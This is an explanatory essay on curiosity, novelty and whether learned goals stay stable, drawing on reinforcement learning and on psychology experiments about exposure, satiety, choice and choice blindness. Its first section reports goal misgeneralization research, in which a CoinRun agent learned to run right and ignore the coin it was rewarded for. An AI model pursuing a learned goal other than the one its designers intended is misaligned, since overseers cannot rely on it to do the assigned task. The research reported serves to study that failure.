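# Novelty, curiosity and whether learned goals stay stable

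## What would it mean for curiosity to change an agent's goals?

Curiosity is a drive to seek new experience or information, whether or not doing so serves another goal. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for decades, and computer scientists have built versions of it into learning machines, chiefly to make them explore. Novelty is how unfamiliar something is to a given person or machine, and researchers usually measure it by how seldom that person or machine has encountered it. Curiosity can be strong. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys gave up juice for advance information about later rewards.

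A drive this strong competes with the person's or machine's other goals. It might also have a more lasting effect by changing what the person or machine wants. Distinguishing these effects requires more precise terms, because everyday words such as "want", "like" and "prefer" combine several quantities that can change separately.

### Reward, stored value, policy and goal

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An agent is whatever learns and acts, which here includes people and animals as well as programs. Reward is the score the agent receives after an action. Stored value is the agent's estimate, learned from past experience, of how much future reward a situation or action leads to. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions in each situation. When a woman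 orders noodles in a restaurant, the reward is roughly her pleasure in eating them, the stored value is how good she expects them to be, and the policy is how she chooses what to order.

The simplest rule for learning a stored value is this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

In symbols, V ← V + α(r − V), where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the rule corrects a fraction of it each time. Suppose the woman starts with no expectations (V = 0), each plate of noodles brings a reward of 10, and α is 0.2. Her stored value rises to 2 after the first plate, 3.6 after the second and 4.88 after the third, and approaches 10. At 10 the error is zero, so more plates don't change the value. Repetition therefore doesn't lower a stored value under this rule unless something first lowers the reward. If she then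 eats the noodles on an evening when she is tired of them and the reward is only 4, her stored value drops from 10 to 8.8. It stays there until she next eats the dish, even after her appetite has come back.

When rewards arrive late, a fuller version of the rule adds the stored value of the next situation to the reward just received. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese. The mouse expected nothing and the cheese is worth 1, so the error is 1. This error raises the value of the sound, which from then on predicts something good.

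In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, and that combines with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start stretching when she learns that it helps, without needing a new goal. They contrast goals with desires, which may never affect behaviour, and with habits, which affect behaviour but may not be rational. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also distinguishes instrumental goals, which are means to an end, from terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. If the runner switches to cycling because it keeps her just as fit, only an instrumental goal has changed. Here, goal change means a lasting change in what an agent pursues for its own sake.

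Reinforcement learning usually simplifies an agent's goal to collecting as much reward as possible over time. Abel and Ho point out that reward numbers get their meaning only from the preferences they express. Different numbers can express the same preferences. If a programmer doubles every reward, every stored value doubles too, but the ranking of the possible policies stays the same. A change in an agent's stored values is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that its goal has changed.

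### One agent, three different targets

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that a single agent's reward, stored value and policy can correspond to different goals. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

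The researchers next looked separately at the two parts of the agent, one of which estimates stored value while the other chooses actions. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed its own stored values should have stopped at the wall, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. The reward was for the coin, but the agent had learned to assign value to the wall and to move right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the basic result and a remedy. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

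This agent probably never had the goal of reaching the coin, so it would be wrong to say that its goal changed. Nobody could see the difference until the coin moved. An agent's "original goal" can mean either the goal its designers assigned or the one it learned. Goal drift, as researchers measure it, is a gradual departure in behaviour from the assigned goal, whatever the cause. An agent can therefore drift a good deal without any change in what it pursues for its own sake.

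How reward relates to what a trained agent wants is still disputed. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes the agent's habits of thought during training, and that the agent will not normally come to value the reward signal itself. The discussion post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward. The CoinRun agent shows that an agent's goal cannot be inferred from its reward function alone, though it does not settle the dispute for all algorithms.

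For people, de Font-Reaulx raises a more basic difficulty. If someone acquires a new final goal by learning, they must have been aiming at something in learning it, and that something then looks like their real goal all along. His answer is that reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. The mind tries to estimate this quantity and act on it, and only the estimates change. On this view, most apparent changes of goal are cases of learning, and nobody has terminal goals in the ordinary sense. That conclusion is hard to accept, and the regress argument doesn't require it, since a goal may also change without the agent learning what is worth wanting. Training gave the CoinRun agent a tendency to head for the right-hand side, though the agent wasn't trying to find out anything about value.

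### Rewards from outside and from within

Curiosity enters the picture as a second source of reward. Extrinsic reward is the signal that scores success at the assigned task, such as the 10 points for the coin. Intrinsic reward is a signal the agent generates for itself, such as a bonus for entering a room it has never seen. Designers have tried many such bonuses, and three of those that Gruaz and colleagues compare come up constantly:

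- Novelty is high when the agent has seldom met the situation before.
- Surprise is high when the outcome was unlikely, given what the agent expected to follow from its action.
- Information gain is high when an observation makes the agent revise its picture of the world a great deal.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) uses a card game from earlier work to show how novelty differs from surprise. A player watches cards turn over one at a time and tries to predict the next. Each card she hasn't seen before is novel, but if every card is new, she soon expects that, so these cards stop surprising her. When an old card turns up again, novelty falls and surprise rises. Researchers don't all use the terms this way, however. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) found 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and included information gain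 as one category.

Unlike the coin, which is still worth 10 points on the thousandth visit, a room's novelty bonus shrinks each time the agent returns. As the bonus shrinks, the learning rule lowers the value stored for that room. An agent that visits a familiar room less often may therefore be working exactly as it did at the start, with the same preference for whatever is new.

### The abandoned dish

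Suppose the woman in the restaurant, who has ordered the same noodles every week for a year, stops ordering them. She may have had enough noodles for today. She may have learned to value them less because the last few plates were poor. She may have learned a fact about them, such as that they are unhealthy. She may want variety for its own sake, or she may no longer care about good food. The waiter sees the same behavior in every case, but other observations would distinguish these explanations.

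| Why she stopped | After a month without the dish | What else would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sated for today | She orders it again, probably much sooner | A different dish may appeal to her even tonight |
| Values it less after poor plates | She still passes it over | Several good plates, free of charge, bring her back by degrees |
| Learned that it is unhealthy | She still passes it over, though she likes the taste as much as ever | News of a healthier recipe brings her back at once |
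| Wants variety | She may well return, since the dish feels fresher | She drops each new favourite after a similar run of meals |
| No longer cares about good food | She still passes it over | She will not walk an extra street for any good meal, old or new |

Checking whether the liking returns after a month is a useful first test, but it only divides the possible explanations into two groups. If the liking returns, the cause could be satiety or a taste for variety. If it doesn't, the cause could be poor meals, bad news or a real loss of interest in food. The case of poor meals is especially difficult because the woman has stopped collecting evidence. The kitchen may have improved months ago, but her stored value won't reflect that until she eats there again.

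New information works differently from new experience. De Font-Reaulx describes wanting a doughnut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less. The desire weakens without another bite or any change in the taste. What the reader cares about, presumably health as well as pleasure, also stays the same.

A taste for variety is the case closest to curiosity, and the easiest to mistake for a change in goals. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop. She doesn't buy the same novel again, because she knows how it ends. A record of her interest in that book alone would show a collapse in preference, even though she has grown fonder of the shop and loves reading as much as before or more. The paper also cites the psychologist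 Daniel Berlyne's distinction between exploring to learn something specific and exploring to relieve boredom. Berlyne doubted that the second had much to do with curiosity. By this distinction, someone who tries a new dish just for a change from noodles is relieving boredom, while someone who wants to know what the dish at the next table tastes like is curious.

She could also order something else only because she hopes to find a dish she likes better. Her reason would then be the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its existing goal if it first finds something out. Risking a disappointing meal tonight may be worthwhile if it could give her a better favourite for the next year.

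### Testing for a goal

Psychologists have a standard laboratory version of the dish problem, called devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward less attractive, and watch whether the animal keeps working. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters fed mice for 45 minutes on either the flavoured liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour, then let them press the lever without getting any food. Mice with only limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they used to earn than the same mice did after eating the other flavour. They were pressing to get that particular food, which was worth less to them that day, though what they wanted in general had not changed.

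A habit, by contrast, runs without any representation of the goal in mind, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, so it can continue after the outcome has lost its appeal. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) found that habitual popcorn eaters in a cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. The woman could likewise keep ordering her noodles long after she had stopped enjoying them, so steady behaviour doesn't prove that the goal behind it is stable.

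These tests can be misleading. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the experimenter doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, people keep working for it because they still want it, and the experimenter wrongly records a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habits even after long training. Before classifying an action as habitual or goal-directed, experimenters need to check that the reward lost its value for that subject.

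### Three changes that look alike

Three different events can look, to an observer, like an agent abandoning its goal. The first is a faded response, often caused by habituation, in which a response weakens as the same stimulus is repeated. Rest or a change of stimulus can reverse it. The second is distraction, in which something new draws the agent away from the task but its goal stays the same. For example, on her way to the restaurant the woman comes across a street market, wanders around it for an hour, and then goes to the restaurant and orders the noodles. The third is goal change, which is lasting. The woman would not care about the noodles, or about eating well, even if she were rested and hungry and there were no market. Learning that the noodles have got worse, or that they are bad for her, can also keep her away for good, but it doesn't fit any of these three categories.

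Curiosity complicates the scheme because an agent can pursue it for its own sake. If the woman has always wanted both good food and variety, then leaving the noodles satisfies a want she had from the start, and her goals haven't changed. They would have changed if her taste for variety had grown at the expense of her taste for good food, and stayed that way. Similarly, a machine with a novelty bonus has had two sources of reward since its designers switched it on. The question is whether time spent seeking novelty alters what it has learned to do about the other reward.

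In a machine, researchers can at least inspect the reward function, the stored values and the policy separately, as Langosco and colleagues did. In people, they have to rely on choices and ratings, and on how these change over time. Neither method measures a goal directly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural tests depend on what the tester already assumed about goals, and that probes of a network depend on how the researcher interprets its internal states. For example, a tennis player who wins every match may want to win, or to win within the hour, and you can't tell which from the scores. Evidence can still help answer which of these changes novelty-seeking causes in people or machines, and whether any of them last once the novelty has gone.

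## Does repetition make people like things more or less?

Psychologists have good evidence that repetition can make people like things more or less. People come to like many unfamiliar things better after meeting them a few times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. People also tire of things, and a food can lose much of its appeal within a single meal. Differences in the number of repetitions, what people thought of the thing at first, and how soon afterwards they rated it explain much of the conflict.

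### When familiarity raises liking

In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc examined 555 adjectives for describing people. Students tended to think they would like people described by the adjectives that appeared more often in print, and the correlation between likeability and the logarithm of frequency was 0.83. Zajonc acknowledged that the influence could run in either direction, since gardeners may grow many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because there are so many. He therefore turned to things his participants had never encountered.

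In Zajonc's first experiment, 72 people practised pronouncing nonsense words from cards, each shown for about two seconds. Of the twelve words, each person saw two once, two twice, two 5 times, two 10 times and two 25 times, and never saw the other two. Zajonc rotated the words among these frequencies from person to person, so that a pleasant-sounding word could not distort the result. He then told the participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less.

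To rule out the possibility that the words had simply become easier to say, Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters resembling Chinese, which people only looked at. He ran it again with yearbook photographs of men, this time asking participants how much they might like each man. The effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters and nine of the twelve faces.

| Material | Average rating if never seen | Average rating after 25 exposures |
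|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 |

The neutral point of the scale is 3, so repetition moved all three kinds of material from slightly bad to slightly good. The participants did not choose what they saw, which matters because choosing a thing can itself change how much people like it. Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from one exposure to two adds as much liking as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, since ten more showings make almost no difference to someone who has already read a word thousands of times.

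In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein pooled 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which psychologists call moderate. Squaring it shows that exposure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking.

The effect also seems to occur only when people start out feeling fairly neutral. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant. Ratings of the unpleasant and very pleasant odours didn't change. Even with neutral material, the effect doesn't always appear. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a team that looked for it with faces and didn't find it. The researchers suggested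 that participants may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone.

### When repetition lowers it

Food is the clearest case of repetition making people like something less. As a person eats a food, it becomes less pleasant relative to foods they haven't eaten, which is called sensory-specific satiety. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls came across it while recording from a single brain cell in a monkey, according to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*. The cell responded to a sweet taste until the monkey had eaten its fill of it. When Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, the cell responded strongly again, this time to the sight of the peanut. He had expected a full monkey's reward cells not to respond to any food.

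In *Sensory specific satiety in man* (1981), Rolls, Rolls and colleagues looked for the same thing in people. They asked 32 volunteers to rate the taste of eight foods, gave them one for lunch, and had them rate all eight again 2 and 20 minutes after the meal. Pleasantness ratings fell more for the food they had eaten than for the others.

A later experiment, reported by Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016) in *Sensory specific satiety*, gives a better idea of the size of the drop. The participants were women who had not eaten for three hours. Forty of them tasted cheese and crackers, crisps, cookies, and cake, ate as much as they wanted of one, and then tasted all four again. They marked each rating on a 100-millimetre line.

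| Change in rating over the meal | Food eaten | Average of the foods not eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of the taste | −24.7 mm | −3.8 mm |
| Desire to eat it | −32.3 mm | −6.6 mm |

The uneaten foods lost some appeal too, but their pleasantness fell only about a sixth as much as that of the eaten food, and the women's desire for them about a fifth as much. Fullness alone should have reduced the appeal of all four foods by similar amounts.

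Most researchers attribute sensory-specific satiety to habituation. One reason is that it has been found over several meals in patients with amnesia, so it doesn't depend on remembering what one has just eaten. Wilkinson and Brunstrom tested a rival idea, that the eaten food seems less appealing because foods out of reach seem more appealing. They told some of the women in their study that they could switch to another food afterwards and told others that they couldn't. This had no reliable effect on the ratings. Appearance does matter, however. In an older experiment they cite, chocolates differed only in colour, and the colour people had eaten lost more of its appeal than the colours they had not.

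People also tend to eat less of a food when their liking for it drops. In a second experiment in *Sensory specific satiety in man*, 24 people received an unexpected second course, and the amount they ate of each food closely matched the change in their liking for it. *Ingestive Classics*, a retrospective published by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, adds that people ate more in the second course when the food was different. Wilkinson and Brunstrom cite a study in which people ate 60 per cent more when they were given four courses instead of one.

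### Curves that rise and then fall

Zajonc's logarithmic curve gets flatter but never turns down, and he warned that it might not hold for very large numbers of exposures. Montoya and colleagues (2017) checked this in a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles. Taken together, the curves had the shape of an upside-down U, which one can write as

liking = a + bn − cn²

where n is the number of exposures and a, b and c are constants, with b and c positive. Early on, the term bn dominates and liking rises. It peaks at n = b/2c, and after that the squared term pulls it down. The shape held for things people saw but not for sounds. As for where the peak lies, *Headlines win elections*, an experiment with invented news about political candidates, notes that about 10 presentations reliably raise liking and that 30 or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of material.

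One explanation of the curve, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, is that people like a moderate level of arousal best. Something very new or complex arouses them too much, and something very familiar or simple arouses them too little. On this theory, someone who turns to a new picture after seeing an old one many times is raising an arousal level that has fallen too low. A serious weakness of the theory, as *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings for automated complexity, familiarity, beauty* points out, is that nobody can work out beforehand where the optimum lies. Almost any rise or fall in liking can therefore be made to fit the theory afterwards.

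The two-factor account instead describes two processes that run at different speeds. As *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises it, a viewer first learns that the new thing is no threat, which makes it more likeable, and too much exposure then makes it boring. As an invented example of how this produces the curve, suppose wariness takes 4 points off the liking for a new thing and halves with every two meetings, while boredom takes off another 0.1 points per meeting. The total penalty starts at 4, falls to about 1 by the eighth meeting, and rises back to 2 by the twentieth. The account also implies that boredom may set in sooner with simple things, because people learn them faster than complex ones.

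Zajonc had some evidence that wariness fades with repetition. He measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, which changes with arousal, while they looked at the nonsense words from his first experiment. The response to a repeated word shrank and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still set off a large response, so people hadn't merely grown used to the laboratory. In the first experiment, other participants had rated these same words more highly with repetition. A fading bodily response to a thing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing interest in it, because their liking for it can grow at the same time.

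### Do people look longest at what they like best?

Studies of infants often report a "novelty preference", meaning only that babies look longer at new pictures. Zajonc doubted that looking had much to do with liking. He suggested that people and animals examine a new thing because they don't yet know whether it is dangerous. He cited work by Harrison, who asked one group of people how much they liked various words, characters and faces, and measured how much another group explored them. The correlations ran from −0.60 to −0.69, so people tended to explore the less likeable items more.

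Gustafsson, Francoeur and colleagues (2021), in *Visual exploration in adults*, measured both looking and liking in the same 45 people. Participants first watched a series of 5 or 15 presentations of pictures from one family, such as a type of passionflower or a type of fractal (an intricate computer-drawn pattern). An eye tracker then recorded where they looked as they saw ten pairs of pictures, each with one from the familiar family and one from a new family. Immediately afterwards, they rated single pictures from 0 (negative) to 9 (positive), including one from a third family they had not seen before.

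After the short series, people looked at both families about equally. After the long one, they looked at the new family more than expected by chance. Researchers have found a similar pattern in infants, except that infants tend to look longer at what they know after only a little exposure. The adults showed no such phase, but the study's researchers think even the short series may have been too long to catch it.

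The ratings are weaker evidence that people prefer moderately familiar things. Pictures from semi-familiar families averaged 5.65, compared with 5.28 for those from the most familiar families, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For pictures people had already seen, the averages were 5.90 and 5.07, a statistically reliable difference. For new pictures, the family's familiarity made no difference.

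The family of pictures that was new in the looking task had appeared ten times by the time of the ratings, and the researchers counted it as semi-familiar. The truly new family had never appeared in the looking task, so the design doesn't show that people look longest at new things but like semi-familiar ones best. If anything, after the long series people had looked longer at the kind of picture they later rated more highly. They may have liked it from the start, or come to like it by looking. Harrison's figures are more direct evidence that looking and liking can differ, although they came from separate groups of people. On either set of results, how long someone looks at a thing is a poor guide to how much they like it.

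### Does the stored value change?

Wilkinson and Brunstrom asked how pleasant the food tasted "right now", which comes closer to measuring reward than stored value. A woman who has just finished her noodles may not want another mouthful but may still expect to enjoy the dish on Friday.

If the drop is only in the momentary response, it should reverse after a break without any new experience of the food. *The time course of sensory specific satiety* describes an experiment that tracked people's ratings for an hour. The pleasantness of each food they ate had fallen furthest two minutes after the meal, and cheese on a cracker, the best liked, then recovered some of its appeal. Because the drop came quickly and didn't deepen as people digested the food, the researchers attributed it mainly to the taste, smell and feel of eating. The lower ratings may not change how much people eat, though, since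 people ate similar amounts in a second course whether or not it was the same food.

A partial recovery in liking for one food over an hour is weak evidence, and some declines last longer. Robins-Hobden, French and Yeomans (2023), in *Exposure effects and sensory-specific satiety*, point out that repeated exposure to a new food over a longer period can make people like it less as well as more. They call the decline monotony. If someone gives up a dish after eating it every week for a year, the cause is more likely to be monotony than satiety, because satiety should have worn off in the week between meals.

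The liking gained from mere exposure seems to last longer than the boredom. Bornstein found that the effect tends to be stronger when some time passes between the exposures and the rating. A plausible reason, based on the two-factor account, is that boredom wears off during the delay while people still remember that the thing was harmless. If that is right, repetition produces a small, lasting increase in liking and a temporary decrease.

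Devaluation experiments, like the one with the lever-pressing mice, help separate stored value from current appetite. Rolls writes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that early in training, an animal that has eaten its fill of a food makes no effort to get it at the very next opportunity.

The simple learning rule cannot produce such an abrupt change. With a learning rate of 0.2, a stored value of 10 would still be 8 after one worthless reward and 6.4 after two, so the animal should give up only gradually. To stop at once, the animal has to know which food the action brings and judge that food by its current appetite. What it has learned about the lever can stay unchanged, so it can use that knowledge when it is hungry again.

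Rolls says that after long training the action becomes a habit, and the animal keeps working for food it no longer wants. It is much less certain that long training does the same to people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. When the reward lost its value, the volunteers with the most practice adjusted about as well as the others. People do have habits, as the cinema-goers with stale popcorn showed, but those habits had formed over years in a familiar setting, and a laboratory task encourages people to keep its goal in mind. Doing something many times therefore doesn't show that a person has stopped caring about the result.

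### Getting used to good and bad fortune

Repetition also works over much longer periods, when a change in someone's circumstances becomes part of daily life. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after a good or bad event. The best-known evidence is in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which reports interviews with 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people left paralysed by accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, a difference small enough to be chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

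This study doesn't show that everyone gets used to everything, though many people cite it as proof. The paralysed group averaged 2.96, well below the others. With only 22 winners, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit, and since they had no ratings from before the win, they couldn't observe anyone adapting.

Larger studies since then have found that adaptation depends on the event. Lucas and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Those who married became a little more satisfied with their lives and then, on average, returned to where they had started, though individuals differed widely. By contrast, Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, found that people's satisfaction fell when they became disabled and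 recovered very little afterward.

Money also has lasting effects. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners with similar players who had won less or nothing. Large prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading, but did much less for their day-to-day happiness. A winner can stop feeling any thrill about the money and still judge that life is better with it.

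## Do choices and new experiences change what people want?

In most of the experiments on repetition, the researchers decided what people saw or ate, but in everyday life people choose for themselves. Psychologists have long suspected that choosing something makes people like it more. If so, trying something new out of curiosity could change people's preferences partly because they chose it.

### Rate, choose, rate again

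The psychologist Jack Brehm reported the classic experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Participants rated a set of household goods, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this pattern the spreading of alternatives, and the procedure the free-choice paradigm.

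The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions clash. Someone who has just turned down a good toaster can ease the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good after all. Another explanation is self-perception theory, in which people work out what they like partly by watching what they do, whether or not they feel any discomfort. A woman who remembers picking the coffee pot concludes that she must like it.

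In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking for one picture is 4 and for another is 6, but her ratings vary by a point or so from one occasion to the next. The first time, she happens to give both pictures a 5. When the experimenter asks her to choose, she will probably take the second picture, because she does like it more. Her next ratings will probably be closer to 4 and 6, since there is no reason for the same errors to occur twice. The experimenter then calculates:

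spread = rise of the chosen picture + fall of the rejected picture = (6 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2

The woman's true likings were 4 and 6 all along, so this apparent two-point change in preference came from errors in her ratings. The experimenter learned from her choice which picture she had underrated. If the experimenter had instead tossed a coin to decide which picture to count as "chosen", the errors would have cancelled out over many people and the average spread would have been zero.

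Chen and Risen proved that the problem arises whenever ratings are right on average but contain some error, and choices reflect preferences better than chance. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this by simulation. They gave simulated participants fixed preferences, ran the experiment 10,000 times, and found that the ratings still spread apart. The ratings also spread more after a hard choice than after an easy one, a result that had looked like strong support for dissonance. If someone has rated one picture 9 and another 3, the experimenter learns almost nothing new from her choice between them, so the choice produces almost no false spread.

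The same mistake can occur without any ratings. In one experiment, young children and capuchin monkeys chose between two items, then chose between the rejected item and a third one. The children and monkeys tended to avoid the rejected item, as if it had lost value. Chen and Risen illustrate the flaw with fruit. Someone who picks an apple over a banana must have one of three orders of preference: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; or cherry, apple, banana. Two of these orders rank the cherry above the banana, so about two thirds of such people should pick the cherry over the banana even if their preferences haven't changed. The experimenters had assumed that only half would.

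### What survives the correction

To solve this problem, Chen and Risen had a comparison group make the same choice after the second round of judgements, so choosing could not have caused any spread in that group. Students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, either before or after the second ranking. In the first experiment, each student made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints. In the second, the experimenters promised students the print they picked, to give dissonance a better chance of appearing.

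| Experiment | Spread when students chose between the rankings | Spread when they chose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Most of the spread in the first experiment, and about half in the second, appeared before the students had made the choice that was supposed to cause it.

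Later experiments suggest that choosing has some effect. Researchers express its size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the problem and got a d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found a d of 0.40. They found no sign that the effect was due to journals favouring positive results. A d of 0.40 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had made the choice first would show the larger spread between ratings of the chosen and rejected options about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

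How long this effect lasts is less clear. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes an early experiment in which the change in ratings of books held steady for half an hour, and another in which the change in ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes. Both used the flawed design. Tali Sharot and colleagues later asked people to rate holiday destinations again about three years after choosing between them, and reported that the change had lasted. Izuma and Murayama point out that the comparison group made its choices three years after the first ratings, when people's answers may have been either more or less erratic than before. They add that the study reported a reliable difference between the groups on the first day but none at the end.

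### Is the act of choosing enough?

Another way to avoid the problem is to make people believe they are choosing when they aren't. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, told participants that two faces would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by intuition. In fact the screen flashed two copies of an unrelated face. The computer then displayed two faces that the participant had earlier rated equally and marked one as her choice. Her real preferences couldn't have guided the choice, so they couldn't create a false spread.

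The twenty people in the first experiment liked the marked faces more afterwards, and their liking for the unmarked faces didn't change. In two further experiments, liking didn't rise when participants believed they had picked the face they liked less, or the rounder face. In a fourth experiment, with 22 people, the experimenters explained the trick before the final ratings. Liking for the marked faces still rose, though their lead over the unmarked faces was no longer statistically reliable.

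These experiments are small, and the result doesn't always appear. Miyagi, Miyatani and Nakao (2017), in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, used the same trick with pictures of landscapes and found no change among 44 people. Neither outcome is strong evidence on its own. If the true effect is about 0.26, a simple test would detect it about one time in five with 20 people and about two times in five with 44.

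Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a much larger experiment with real money and no deception. They recruited 840 people in Britain and published their analysis plan in advance. One of their gambles had a 32 per cent chance of paying £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some participants first chose between this gamble and an obviously worse one, for example one with only a 27 per cent chance of the larger prize, so they took the original. Others chose between it and an obviously better gamble, so they turned the original down. The experimenters thus controlled the choice, and it revealed nothing about the person's taste for risk. Everyone then chose between the original gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

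The main analysis covered 586 people, after the researchers excluded those who had picked an obviously worse gamble at least once. Over eight pairs, people who had earlier chosen the original gambles picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had earlier rejected them. A separate group that had never seen these gambles picked them 6.06 times on average, so familiarity made no difference either. The researchers had planned for 650 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 four times out of five, so they could have missed a very small one.

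This is good evidence that choosing alone doesn't change people's preferences among simple gambles. It is weaker evidence against dissonance, because turning down an obviously worse gamble involves no sacrifice and needs no justification. It also teaches people nothing about themselves, since anyone who likes money would do the same. Choices between foods are different because each option has its own attractions. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that people's later choices between foods were best explained by each chosen item gaining some value and each rejected item losing some. Together, the experiments suggest that choosing changes preferences mostly when people find the choice hard or think it reveals something about their tastes.

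### Defending a choice one never made

If people learn what they like by watching themselves choose, it should be possible to mislead them. In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to swap it for the other one. According to *Thinking and Intelligence*, a university textbook chapter, the 120 students noticed 13 per cent of the switches at once and mentioned about 10 per cent more later. In the remaining cases they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

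The manipulation also works with political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly changed people's answers to match the opposite political camp during a Swedish election campaign, then asked them to explain their views. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

Some of this apparent blindness may be politeness or uncertainty. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers than genuine ones, even when they hadn't reported the change. Unlike the Swedish researchers,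 Rieznik and colleagues found no effect on how people intended to vote.

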